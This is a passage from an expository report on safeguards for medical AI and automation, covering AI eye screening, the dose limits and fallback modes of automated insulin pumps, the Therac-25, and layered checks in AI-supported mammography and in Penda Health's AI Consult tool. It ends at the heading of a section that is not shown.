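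The cleanest of the six comparisons is a randomised trial in Rwanda, in which the AI assessed every patient and the groups differed only in when they heard the result. Of the patients who heard immediately that they needed a specialist, 51.5% attended, compared with 39.6% of those who heard three to five days later. This is a useful gain, but almost half of the first group still did not go. The trial also excluded people with ungradable images. Attendance could well be lower among them, because a blurred photograph is a weaker reason to travel than a finding of eye damage.

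### Better photographs, local thresholds and human checks

The most direct remedy is to take fewer ungradable images. A quality check during the visit lets the operator retake a poor image before the patient leaves. In Liberia, operators made up to two more attempts, but more than a quarter of all the images they took were still ungradable. A retake helps if the patient blinked, but not if the patient has a cataract or the room is badly lit.

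Changing the room can do more to reduce ungradable images. In Moga, uncontrolled lighting and power problems at first made 26% of images ungradable. The team sealed the windows, had patients sit in the dark for at least two minutes so their pupils would widen naturally, and improved the equipment and seating. The ungradable share fell to 4.4%. Because the team made these changes together, it is unclear which one mattered most.

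Eye drops widen the pupils more reliably. Tran and colleagues reported that at American primary care sites where most operators had never photographed a retina, 90% of patients had usable images at the first attempt, and 97% did once staff dilated the pupils of those who needed it. In the example above, reducing the ungradable share from 10% to 3% would cut referrals from 262 to 205. The Indian clinics that use ARDA follow a similar rule, taking up to three photographs of each eye and using drops only if all of them fail. But *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* notes that restrictive policies often prevent field workers in poorer countries from dilating pupils.

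Clinics can also adjust the thresholds to their own patients. Poschkamp and colleagues did this with a second program, RetCAD, which scores the severity of disease from 0 to 5, even for images it recommends rejecting. With the manufacturer's threshold, it detected 70.4% of the patients who needed referral. After the team lowered the threshold to 0.1, it detected 93.6% and missed 2 severe cases instead of 13. Referrals rose from 369 to 766, and a clinic without room for the extra 397 would gain little from the higher sensitivity. As in the Danish X-ray study, the team set and tested the threshold on the same patients, so the gain may be overstated.

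ARDA's developers say that each institution could in principle adjust the quality threshold too. A clinic with a specialist on site can use a strict check. If the nearest specialist is a day's journey away, it may be better to accept more borderline images and have a person read them remotely, as Google's team eventually arranged in Thailand. England's programme has an advantage because it already employs graders. In the trials there, images that the AI flagged went to a human grader, so a false alarm took a few minutes of staff time and the patient did not have to travel.

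None of these measures finds a patient whom the AI has wrongly cleared. To catch such patients, an evaluation of 20,258 English screening episodes included human review of a random 10% of the negative results. ARDA's operators randomly sample about 400 positive and negative images every quarter and have three eye doctors grade each one. Among the 146 patients in Brant's sample with severe or proliferative retinopathy, ARDA underestimated the severity in four but still rated them ill enough to refer, so none of the 146 went without a referral. By the rule of three, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 2%. The sample also included only images on which all three doctors reached agreement, which probably excluded some of the hardest.

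Reviewing a random sample measures how often the AI is wrong but protects few of the patients it misjudges. In the example with 3% ungradable, the programme sends home 795 people, of whom about ten have the disease, and a reviewer who reads a tenth of their images will see one of those ten on average. The reviewer should also record whether each image was readable. In Moga, that would have exposed the faulty quality check quickly, because human graders could not read the images of about one in 15 eyes that the AI accepted.

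## Dose limits and fallback modes in automated insulin delivery

An automated insulin pump changes its dose every few minutes, often while the patient is asleep, without anyone approving each change. Its safeguards therefore have to work before anyone notices a problem, whereas in eye screening a specialist usually has days or weeks to correct a mistake.

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia (low blood glucose), which can lead to seizures and unconsciousness. Too little causes hyperglycaemia (high blood glucose), which can lead to ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood. Switching off an insulin pump is therefore safe only for a short time.

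### From sensor to pump

An automated system works in a loop:

1. A sensor under the skin estimates the glucose level and transmits it.
2. An algorithm, running on the pump or on a phone, calculates how much insulin to give.
3. The pump delivers that amount under the skin.
4. The sensor picks up the effect, and the loop starts again, usually within 5 to 12 minutes.

The pump supplies a steady background flow, called the basal rate, and larger single doses, called boluses, mainly for meals. Most systems are "hybrid", meaning they adjust insulin automatically but rely on the user to enter meals.

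The main difficulty is that insulin acts slowly and the pump can't take it back. Blauw, Keith-Hynes and colleagues (2016) explain in *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* that even fast insulin peaks about 90 minutes after delivery and may keep working for up to eight hours. The algorithm must therefore track insulin that is still active, or it would dose several times for the same high reading.

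### Conventional control and learned models

Most of these algorithms come from conventional control engineering. Blauw and colleagues list three common types. The simplest to write down is proportional-integral-derivative control:

insulin rate = a × (gap between glucose and target) + b × (gap added up over time) + c × (speed at which glucose is changing)

Engineers choose the weights a, b and c. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, the first hybrid system the FDA approved, uses the same three quantities and earlier insulin doses (Ozer, Cooper and colleagues, 2021, *Fast Acting Insulin Aspart Compared with Insulin Aspart in the Medtronic 670G*).

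Model predictive control uses equations for how insulin and food affect glucose. It predicts the result of different doses and picks the dose that should keep glucose closest to the target. Fuzzy logic, the third type, applies graded rules such as "if glucose is high and rising slowly, give a little more".

*Safety of User-Initiated Intensification of Insulin Delivery Using Cambridge Hybrid Closed-Loop Algorithm* (Ware, Wilinska and colleagues, 2022) describes CamAPS FX, a phone app based on research at the University of Cambridge, as a predictive controller with "adaptive learning". This means the app adjusts its settings to the user within a structure that engineers designed. Tandem's Control-IQ+ also acts on predicted glucose values, according to the FDA.

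In reinforcement learning, the method behind the AI Clinician, the program learns the dosing policy itself. *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies* (Gasca Garcia, Thabit and colleagues, 2025) cites research that used reinforcement learning to adjust both basal and bolus doses. The safeguards described below check the dose the algorithm produces, so they could be used with a learned model as well as a conventional one.

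### Limits on the dose

Blauw and colleagues recommend a separate safety layer that examines every request for insulin and blocks or reduces unsafe ones. In simplified form:

- if glucose is too low or falling fast, dose = 0
- otherwise, dose = the requested dose or the cap, whichever is smaller

Unlike a penalty during training, the cap rules out every dose above it, as long as the safety layer and the pump work properly.

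The 670G recalculates its cap every 24 hours from the user's total daily dose, so a small child has a much lower cap than an adult. The cap limits how fast excess insulin can build up, but a slow build-up can still be dangerous. Suppose someone needs 1 unit an hour, the cap is 3 units an hour, and each unit lowers this person's glucose by 2 mmol/L (millimoles per litre). If the sensor reads much too high for two hours, the pump can give 4 extra units, which would eventually lower the person's glucose from a slightly high 10 mmol/L to a dangerous 2.

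Glucose sensors sometimes read too high. The American College of Physicians (2024) reported a recall of some FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors for this reason, with two known injuries.

The next safeguard is to suspend insulin delivery. *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility...* (Musolino, Allen and colleagues, 2019) sets out the rules for a trial of the Cambridge algorithm in children and adolescents. Insulin stops when the sensor reads 4.3 mmol/L or less, or when glucose is falling rapidly. Hypoglycaemia begins at 3.9 mmol/L, so the safety margin is 0.4 mmol/L.

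This margin is smaller than the typical sensor error at the time of Blauw's review, when the better sensors differed from a reference blood test by about 11% to 12% on average. If true glucose is 3.9 mmol/L and the sensor reads 12% too high, it shows 4.4, and the pump keeps delivering insulin unless the rule about falling glucose stops it. Sensors were also less accurate at low glucose levels than at normal ones. A wider margin would catch more of these cases, but it would also suspend insulin more often when people need it.

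The 670G also limits how long it can stay at its maximum or minimum automatic rate. After 4 hours at the maximum or 2.5 hours at the minimum, it switches to a cautious "safe basal" rate for up to 1.5 hours. If the problem continues, it leaves automatic mode. It also leaves automatic mode if glucose stays above 16.7 mmol/L for one hour or above 13.9 mmol/L for three hours.

These limits make sense because four hours of maximum insulin should bring glucose down. If it hasn't, the tube may have come loose or the sensor may be wrong, so there is no good reason for the algorithm to continue.

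### What still works when a part fails

In the Cambridge trial, if sensor readings stop or the phone running the algorithm goes out of range, the pump returns to a preprogrammed basal rate within 30 minutes. This is a "fallback mode", the term in IEC 60601-1-10, the international standard for medical equipment that controls a patient's body through feedback, for the state a device enters when it can't continue feedback control. Blauw and colleagues recommend switching to the fallback after about 10 to 20 minutes without glucose readings.

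When the sensor fails, the system falls back to a preset rate, which is roughly what the user would get from an ordinary pump. Giving no insulin would eventually lead to ketoacidosis. Keeping the last automatic rate could be worse, because the algorithm might have been correcting a high reading when the sensor failed.

The Cambridge system shows graceful degradation, the loss of functions in steps, particularly clearly:

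| What has failed | What the pump still does | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Sets a new rate every 10 minutes, with a cap and suspension | Enter meals |
| The phone or its link to the pump | Gives the preset rate and suspends insulin at low glucose | Enter meals and correct high glucose |
| The sensor | Gives the preset rate, without suspension | Test blood from a fingertip and correct both high and low glucose |
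| The pump or its tube | Nothing | Inject insulin |

The pump can still suspend insulin without the phone because it receives the sensor's signal directly and has its own low-glucose rule, initially set at 3.9 mmol/L. If everything ran through the phone, losing it would disable both functions at once.

Separate devices also have more wireless links that can fail. Radio waves travel poorly through water, so the signal can drop out when the user's body is between the sensor and the receiver. Some developers prefer to combine the components in one device, which reduces these failures but may leave less running if that device breaks.

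A faulty processor can't be trusted to deliver even the preset rate. Blauw and colleagues suggest a second "safety processor" that checks the first and, if it finds a fault, stops the pump immediately and sounds an alarm. The two should preferably come from different manufacturers, so that they are less likely to share a fault.

Because every fallback eventually relies on the user, the review also recommends that systems raise an alarm only when the user has to act, show clearly whether automatic control is on, and display recent doses. Without the dose history, someone who takes over can't tell how much insulin is still active and may give too much.

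### How often the system hands over

*Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Carlson, Sherr and colleagues, 2022) followed 157 adolescents and adults who used the 670G's successor for about three months. Participants spent 94.9% of the time in automatic mode and had 1.2 exits from it per person per week. The most common reasons were the user switching automatic mode off (0.3 a week), a missed blood-test calibration of the sensor (0.3) and an expired sensor (0.2).

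About a quarter of the exits happened overnight (midnight to 6 a.m.). Those six hours are a quarter of the day, so exits were about as frequent per hour at night as in the daytime. A typical user would have about 16 night-time exits a year.

The remaining 5.1% of the time is about eight and a half hours a week. If all of it followed exits, each exit lasted about seven hours on average, which is long enough for a badly chosen preset rate to do harm.

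The share of time with glucose between 3.9 and 10 mmol/L still rose from 68.8% to 74.5%, and nobody had severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis during a combined 14,134 days (about 39 years) of automatic use. By the rule of three, however, the true rate of either event could be as high as 8 per 100 users per year.

The trial had no control group. It excluded people who had recently had severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis, and it required a caregiver to be in the building at night. The Cambridge trial required participants to live with someone trained to give glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. These safety requirements were sensible, but they meant that the trials tested fallback under better conditions than many users have at home.

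The older 670G handed over more often. Ozer and colleagues compared two types of insulin in 37 adults who used it and had agreed to aim for at least 80% of the time in automatic mode. They managed only 68% to 69%. Adding up the exits for both insulins gives:

| Reason for leaving automatic mode | Exits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High glucose for too long | 359 | 30% |
| Too long at the maximum rate | 194 | 16% |
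| Too long at the minimum rate | 144 | 12% |
| User switched automatic mode off | 171 | 14% |
| User suspended the pump | 9 | 1% |
| Unidentified | 317 | 27% |

This is between two and just over three exits per person per week. The system's own limits on high glucose and extreme dosing caused at least 58% of them, whereas the most common reasons in the later trial were the user's choice and routine sensor maintenance.

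Carlson and colleagues cite earlier research in which 670G users named frequent exits and calibration requests as reasons for giving up the system. Medtronic designed the successor to have fewer exits. A user who abandons automation loses all its protection, including the suspension of insulin at low glucose, so a safeguard that interrupts too often can leave people less safe than a more lenient one.

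The best evidence that the redesign helped is a randomised trial, summarised by Carlson's team, in which 113 adolescents and young adults used each system for 12 weeks. They spent 67% of the time in the target range with the newer system and 63% with the 670G. One person had severe hypoglycaemia while using the newer system, but one case is too few to tell whether the risk changed. The newer system also gives automatic correction doses, so the improvement may not be due to fewer exits.

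### A preset rate that nobody has checked

Gasca Garcia and colleagues write that all current closed-loop systems return to the user's preset basal rate if they fail. Tandem's algorithm also uses this rate in its normal calculations, and the Omnipod 5 also returns to it if glucose has been high for a set time.

Clinicians often leave the basal rate unchanged for several months between appointments, even though insulin needs can change quickly, especially in children. Automation may make this worse. On an ordinary pump, a wrong basal rate soon causes high or low glucose readings, but an algorithm corrects for it every few minutes, so neither the user nor the clinician has much reason to notice.

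To check the accuracy of preset basal rates, the researchers analysed about 45 days of records from each of 12 adults. They removed the periods around large glucose peaks, which usually follow meals, and measured how much glucose changed in each hour of a typical day. Glucose should stay level if the basal rate is perfect. They classed the rate as wrong in 286 of the 288 hourly results.

That figure is less alarming than it sounds because it counts any change, however small, as an error. The changes ranged from a fall of 1.4 mmol/L in an hour to a rise of 2.6. If the largest rise continued for three hours, it would take someone from 7 mmol/L to almost 15. Some of these changes may have come from exercise or small snacks that the method did not remove, and 12 people are too few to show how common large errors are.

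One proposed method recalculates the preset rate from each 45 days of data, but it has not yet been tested to see whether it produces better rates for patients. An automated system could also compare the preset rate with the insulin it has been giving and warn the user when the two diverge.

People can suddenly come to depend on their preset insulin rates, as a recall of Control-IQ+ software showed. According to ItsRecalled, a site that republishes FDA data, version 7.9 could fill a gap in sensor readings incorrectly if glucose was above about 14 mmol/L at either end of the gap. The pump could then give too much or too little insulin. According to the FDA's record, users should turn off Control-IQ+ immediately and let the pump follow their programmed profile. The recall covered only 85 units, but the same instruction for a widely used version would put thousands of people on their preset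 rates at once.

### Caps during illness

An infection can raise a person's insulin needs well above normal. Ware and colleagues explain that automated systems often give too little insulin during infections, in the days before a menstrual period and with high-fat meals, because of their safety limits. Users then add manual doses. If they overestimate how much they need, they can cause the hypoglycaemia that the limits were meant to prevent.

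CamAPS FX has a "Boost" mode for these situations that raises automatic insulin delivery by about 35% for a period the user chooses. The algorithm still responds to glucose readings, and Boost becomes inactive once glucose reaches the target. This is safer in principle than a manual dose, which the user cannot reduce once the pump has delivered it.

Ware's team compared 1,785 days on which 76 people used Boost for at least half an hour with 2,148 days on which they did not use it:

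| | Days with Boost | Days without Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Time below 3.9 mmol/L | 3.18% | 3.28% |
| Time below 3.0 mmol/L | 0.60% | 0.57% |
| Time above 16.7 mmol/L | 2.37% | 0.98% |

The similar figures for low glucose are encouraging but do not prove the researchers' conclusion that Boost is safe for all age groups. People mostly turned Boost on when their glucose was high. One might expect less hypoglycaemia than usual on such days, so an equal amount could hide a small added risk. The analysis also treated each calendar day separately, so if someone used Boost at 11 p.m. and had low glucose at 2 a.m., the low reading counted towards the next day.

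The study also left out days when the system was in automatic mode less than 70% of the time, which may have included some of the worst illnesses. It did not compare Boost with manual correction doses, so it can't show which is safer during illness.

### When the sensor reads too low

Suspending insulin delivery protects people only if the low glucose reading is real. If the reading is false, the pump withholds insulin from someone whose glucose may already be high.

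Small errors of this kind are routine. Lying on a sensor can lower its readings for 15 to 30 minutes, mostly at night, and pausing insulin for that long does little harm. A faulty sensor can read low for much longer. The return to a preset rate doesn't help then, because it happens when readings are missing, and wrong readings still arrive on time and look like correct ones.

In November 2025, Abbott told customers to stop using certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors because they could show falsely low glucose levels. MedTech Dive reported that the problem involved about 3 million sensors in the United States and came from one production line. At that point, Abbott knew of 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths worldwide; 57 of the events and none of the deaths were in the United States. By 7 January 2026, the number of serious injuries had risen to 860 and the number of deaths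 was still seven, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*.

Nobody has published how many of these people were using automated pumps. The FDA describes harm resulting from users' own decisions, such as eating too much carbohydrate or skipping insulin because the reading looked low. But its notice also includes instructions for people whose sensor is connected to an insulin delivery device, and Abbott's *The easy choice for your patients using AID systems* promotes the Libre 3 Plus for automated insulin delivery. People using automated pumps were therefore probably among those with affected sensors, but the figures don't show whether any of them were injured.

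An automated pump whose sensor read falsely low would make the same mistake as a person who trusted the reading, and could repeat it every few minutes all night. The time limit on minimum dosing would help, because a pump with the 670G's rules would stop following the low reading after 2.5 hours and give some insulin again. Such exits annoyed users when nothing was wrong, but a system without a similar limit could withhold insulin for as long as the false reading lasted.

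The FDA advises people to check with a blood glucose meter when a reading doesn't match their symptoms, which works only if they are awake and have symptoms they recognise. With a second sensor, the system could detect automatically when the two readings disagree. Blauw and colleagues found no consensus on whether this was necessary or practical. Two sensors from the same faulty production line could also both read low.

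### Pumps that stop for a false alarm

A pump can also stop because it wrongly detects a fault. According to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), which relays a November 2026 FDA announcement, some Tandem Mobi pumps raised false alarms about blocked tubes. Each alarm suspended insulin until the user acknowledged it and restarted delivery. By 28 October 2026, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths.

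If the tube is blocked, suspending delivery does almost no further harm, because the user is already getting little or no insulin. Suspension may also prevent a built-up dose from arriving all at once when the blockage clears. But if the alarm is false, suspension cuts off the insulin, and a user who sleeps through the alarm gets none until morning. The preset rate would at least have provided a basic supply overnight.

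Other Tandem recalls involved parts that have nothing to do with measuring or delivering insulin:

- Mobi software could wrongly detect a failure of the motor that makes the pump vibrate for alerts, as the FDA explains. MedTech Dive reported that this stopped insulin delivery and that Tandem knew of four serious injuries.
- Faulty speaker wiring could stop insulin delivery in some t:slim X2 pumps, according to the FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction*. HCAM's *FDA Alert* gives a total of 59 injuries and no deaths.
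- A phone app kept crashing and restarting, which drained the pump's battery until it shut down, according to a 2024 recall record from the FDA. Cardiovascular Business' *FDA announces Class I recall after insulin pump software causes 224 injuries* gives the number of injuries in its title.

These counts come from company reports and don't include the number of people who used the pumps, so they aren't enough to judge how risky each fault was or whether Tandem's pumps are worse than others.

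A speaker failure does not make a pump's basal rate wrong. The user might not learn of a later, more serious fault, which is a reason to stop the pump. But a pump that kept delivering the preset rate and sent its warnings by vibration and to the user's phone would give the user time to arrange a replacement.

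## Second readers and layered checks

Other layered checks, such as two radiologists reading one scan or a program checking a doctor's prescription, need to be as independent as the two processors in an insulin pump. The second check helps only by catching mistakes that the first one misses, so a hospital needs to know how often both fail on the same patient.

Hansson counts multiple independent barriers among the main practices of safe design. Sweden, for example, plans to put its nuclear waste in copper canisters, pack clay around them and bury them deep in rock. If the copper fails for a reason nobody included in the calculations, the clay and rock should still hold the waste.

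### Two miss rates and a correlation

Suppose that one check misses a share *p* of the dangerous cases and another misses a share *q*. The share that both miss is:

joint miss rate = *pq* + ρ√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two checks' misses. It is 0 if they miss cases independently, and positive if they tend to miss the same ones. With two checks that each miss 10%:

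| Correlation (ρ) | Missed by both |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

If two checks each miss 10% of cases, together they miss 1% only when their misses are uncorrelated (ρ = 0). At ρ = 0.5 they miss 5.5%, and at ρ = 1 they miss 10%, so the second check adds nothing.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses, killing some and seriously injuring others.

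According to Computing Cases' *System Safety*, the Therac-25 ran entirely on software, and its designers removed many of the hardware interlocks, which physically stop a machine from operating in a dangerous state. Earlier models had used software mainly to make the machine easier to operate. In the Therac-25, software controlled the treatment and did most of the safety checking, so one fault could make both fail.

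The older Therac-20 contained the same software error that was implicated in deaths at Tyler, Texas, but *The Therac-25 Incidents* explains that the older machine's hardware interlocks limited the consequences. Any good safety record on the Therac-20 was therefore partly due to the interlocks, and was weak evidence that the software would be safe without them.

A second program would not necessarily have made the Therac-25 safer. Leveson and Turner note that most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in the requirements, such as a situation nobody thought to include, rather than from coding errors. Two programs written to the same requirements would share the omission. Two medical models trained on the same incomplete records could have a similar problem. Even a hardware backup may be less independent than it looks, because software often controls the hardware backups that remain,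 as Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25*, a retrospective 30 years on.

### One radiologist or two in Sweden

Breast screening has the best evidence on AI as part of a layered check. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram, which finds more cancers than a single reading but takes a great deal of time, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether a program could decide which women needed the second reader. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure:

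1. A program called Transpara gives each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist reads those with scores of 1 to 9. Two read those with a score of 10, and the second can see the first one's assessment.
3. For scores of 8 to 10, the program also marks suspicious areas. The radiologist first reads the images without the marks and then looks at them again with the marks.
4. For the 1% with the highest risk, radiologists have instructions to recall the woman for more tests unless the finding is obviously a false alarm.
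5. If the program fails to produce a score, the mammogram gets the ordinary double reading.

The last step is a sensible fallback, and the trial needed it for 306 of the first 39,996 women in the AI group. Of the 39,996, 92% had scores of 1 to 9 and so had only one reader. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. The researchers also planned a safety analysis after 80,000 women, and could have stopped the trial then if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women. The actual rate was 6.1, against 5.1 with standard reading.

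Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the risk scores, hoping this would lead to fewer false alarms on low-risk images and fewer missed cancers in high-risk ones. But one wrong score can weaken two barriers at once. If a woman with cancer gets a low score, she loses her second reader, and the remaining reader knows that the program rated her as low-risk.

Among 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, the single readers found only six cancers. There may have been few to find, or the readers may have missed some. To tell which, the trial had to count interval cancers, which are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

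### What the Swedish trial found

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of the same women, gives the counts of detected cancers and readings.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
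|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial mainly aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did so. This is a very good result for a procedure that cut the radiologists' readings by 44%.

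The rise in sensitivity needs more careful interpretation, because most of it comes from extra detections and only a small part from women who were spared a later diagnosis. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, while the published rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference of 11.

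Altogether, the AI group had about 420 cancers and the other group about 355. The trial assigned women at random, so the true numbers should have been similar. Some of the extra 65 were probably cancers that standard screening would have found at the next round. Others may have been overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused trouble. The AI group had 68 in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and sometimes never do, compared with 45 in the other group. About half of the difference was high-grade disease, which is more likely to matter, so overdiagnosis is unlikely to explain all of it. Results from later screening rounds should help settle the question.

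All the readings took place at one Swedish centre, with one program and one type of mammography machine. The radiologists were mostly experienced. Lång and colleagues warn that people could come to rely too much on the AI as they get used to it.

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, kept the checks more separate. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the study's radiologists did not see the AI's results, and a high AI score sent a mammogram to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Two radiologists plus the AI did better than two radiologists alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus the AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists. It advises against pooling the trials because they addressed different questions, so it remains unclear whether hiding the score works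 better than showing it.

### Cancers that both the program and the radiologists miss

A Norwegian study makes it possible to estimate ρ for AI and radiologists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a program that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers, which the radiologists had not found.

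If radiologists find 73.8% of cancers, as in the standard group in Sweden, and any cancer the program rates below the top score counts as a miss, then radiologists miss 26% of cancers, the program misses 24% and both miss 14%. If the misses were independent, both would miss only 6%. The correlation between their misses is therefore roughly 0.4, though this estimate combines figures from two countries.

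Some of this correlation is unavoidable when both checks use the same image. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which only about 20% to 30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. Many of the others may have been invisible or not yet present, in which case no second reader of that image could have found them. A different kind of scan might find some of them.

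The newer version clearly improved on cancers found at screening, giving 93.5% of them the top score, but did not improve on interval cancers, giving 44.5% of them the top score. By the same calculation, ρ rises to about 0.55. As in the SA-ROC comparison of two mammography programs, the version that looks better overall is not necessarily better at the particular task. A hospital choosing a second reader should ask how many cancers the program finds among those its own radiologists missed.

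### A prompt after the radiologist has decided

In Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and if either finds it suspicious, a group of radiologists discusses it. The PRAIM study added AI to this routine at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed data on 461,818 women. The AI software came from Vara, the Berlin company that later won approval for autonomous reporting, and some of the researchers worked there.

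The program tagged the least suspicious mammograms, a little over half of the total, as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious ones. The radiologist read these without any marks, and if they found nothing wrong, the program showed a prompt marking the suspicious area. The radiologist could then change the verdict or reject the prompt.

| In the AI group | Number of women |
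|---|---|
| Screened | 260,739 |
| Program's score high enough for a prompt | 3,959 |
| Prompt appeared because a radiologist had passed the scan | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the prompt | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled for more tests | 541 |
| Cancer found | 204 |

The prompt appeared for fewer than 1 in 100 women, radiologists accepted it 48% of the time, and about 1 in 11 prompts led to a cancer diagnosis. Few of the alerts described so far do as well. Radiologists commit to a judgment before they learn that the program disagrees, which helps keep the checks independent.

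Eisemann and colleagues state that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. The other radiologist might have caught some of them, but the claim is probably close to the truth. The 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, close to the study's estimate of 1.0 per 1,000 for the AI's total effect. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the 1,156 prompts that radiologists rejected. The researchers plan to follow these women for two to three years.

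The "normal" tag works differently, because radiologists can see it before they look at the images. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged mammograms and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor a prompt. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged mammograms, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the comparison group, where radiologists read without the AI viewer, they found 25 among 107,164, or 2.3 per 10,000. One would expect this if the tag made radiologists look less carefully, but the numbers are small and the two groups were not alike.

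### What PRAIM leaves open

In PRAIM, radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI viewer, so women were not assigned to groups at random. Some radiologists read the "normal" mammograms in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for examining suspicious images. The researchers had not foreseen this habit, which left the comparison group with more of the women who were likely to have cancer.

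The team had to change its analysis plan. It gave most weight to radiologists who had used both viewers in similar proportions, and it adjusted for whether the program had tagged the mammogram as normal. The correction made a large difference:

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
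| Women recalled, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment more than doubled the apparent gain in detection, from about 8% to 17.6%, and turned a higher recall rate into a slightly lower one. The correction is reasonable because the team knew how the bias had arisen and found almost no effect when it ran the same analysis on a placebo intervention. But it can account only for differences that the team measured or that follow from those it measured. For example, if radiologists also chose the AI viewer when they were less rushed, part of the benefit could come from the extra time.

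MASAI's randomised result makes it much more believable that detection really increased. Overdiagnosis remains a concern in both studies. In PRAIM, 0.6 of the 1.0 additional cancers detected per 1,000 women were in situ, and the increase in invasive cancers was not statistically significant.

### A program that checks clinicians' notes

A mammography program has the same image as the radiologist. AI Consult, a tool at the Kenyan clinic network Penda Health, has only what the clinician has typed, so it depends much more on the person it is checking. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works. Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a year's internship. Each time the officer finishes a part of the record, such as the symptoms, the diagnosis or the drugs, the software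 sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. The answer comes back as a colour:

- **Green:** a tick appears and the officer carries on.
- **Yellow:** a bell appears, and the officer can choose whether to open the advice.
- **Red:** a pop-up appears, and the officer has to acknowledge it before continuing but may leave the decision unchanged.

Penda added the green tick because officers had been waiting in case a warning appeared. The tick also confirms that the check has run, which staff can't tell from a sepsis program that shows nothing for healthy patients.

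In early 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians at 15 clinics, in a study of almost 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing who had used AI. After a month's induction, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Judging by the published figures, the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%, a worthwhile improvement that still leaves many errors.

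The physicians judged written notes and often disagreed about what counted as an error. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may be in documentation rather than care. Visits with the tool took a median of 16.4 minutes, compared with 13.0 without it. Among patients who answered a follow-up call eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI Consult group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

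### Warnings that changed nothing

A checking program prevents an error only if it flags the error and the clinician then corrects it:

share of errors prevented = share flagged × share of those corrected

If a program flags 70% of errors and clinicians correct 20% of those, it prevents 14% of all errors. Penda tracked the correction rate by counting visits "left in red", those where the last check of at least one part of the record was still red. The tool ran silently for clinicians without access, so Penda could make the same count for them.

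At first, clinicians in both groups left 35% to 40% of visits in red, so the warnings were having little effect. Some warnings arrived too late because the system was slow. Penda sped it up, appointed experienced users to coach their colleagues, and told clinicians how they ranked against others. The share of visits left in red fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other. The AI group made 4% fewer treatment errors than the other group during the induction month, which was not a statistically significant difference, and 13% fewer afterwards.

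The 12 patient safety reports that staff filed during the study show several ways the second barrier can fail. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because red alerts did not yet appear reliably. In three other cases, one involving a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy, the tool did not suggest a safer alternative. In three more, the tool could not have helped because the clinician had not entered the necessary details or the patient had left early.

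### The later trial

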